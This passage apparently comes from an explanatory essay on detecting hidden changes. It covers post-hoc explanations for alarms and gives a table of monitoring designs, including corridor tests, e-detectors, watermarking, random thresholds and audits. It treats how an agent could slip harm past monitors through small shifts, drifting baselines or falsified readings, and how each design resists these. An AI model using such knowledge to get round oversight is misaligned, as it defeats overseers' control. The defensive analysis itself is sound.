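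More often, people look for an explanation after the alarm. Bastian and colleagues could match most of the changes detected in the German polls to events in the news, such as state elections and scandals, but they did not claim that these events caused the changes. A reader could probably find a plausible news event near almost any date, and staff at a busy plant could do the same with repairs, deliveries and shift changes. At THORP, the belief that the plant could not leak made a calculation error seem the most likely explanation.

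A prediction made beforehand is much better evidence. If engineers announce that a new sensor will raise the readings by 0.3 from Monday and leave the other signals unchanged, the operator can subtract 0.3 and keep testing the remainder against the old baseline. A reviewer can also check the explanation against something the agent does not control, such as a delivery record or a separate instrument. Where no such check exists, accepting a change partly means deciding how much undetected harm the operator can tolerate. In the corridor test, someone makes that decision explicitly by choosing Δ.

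The table compares the designs, assuming that an operator uses each on its own.

| Design | Change too small for the noise or slack | Evidence forgotten by a window | Drift absorbed by a moving baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference with a corridor | Tolerates anything inside the corridor | Averages all data since the last detected change | Prevents it |
| Several time scales | Detects smaller shifts, but slowly | Prevents it up to the longest scale | Prevents it if the reference contains no drift |
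| E-detector | Tolerates anything within the accepted range | Prevents it | Prevents it if the accepted range stays fixed |
| More independent sensors | Increases the evidence per step | No effect | No effect |
| Watermarking | Exposes fabricated readings, not small real shifts | No effect | No effect |
| Sign and order tests | Catch one-sided or patterned residuals | Still forget older data | Depends on the model behind the residuals |
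| Kurt and colleagues' three tests | Help with small, erratic false data | The main test carries evidence forward | Probably still allow some |
| Random thresholds | Limit falsified readings, not small real shifts | No effect | No effect |
| Hard limits | Cap the harm | Need no past data | Prevent it, since the limit stays fixed |
| Reviewed baseline updates | No effect | No effect | Prevent it if reviewers check against the original |
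| Independent audits | Find any loss larger than the measurement error | Find losses that have accumulated | Prevent it if auditors measure the quantity directly |
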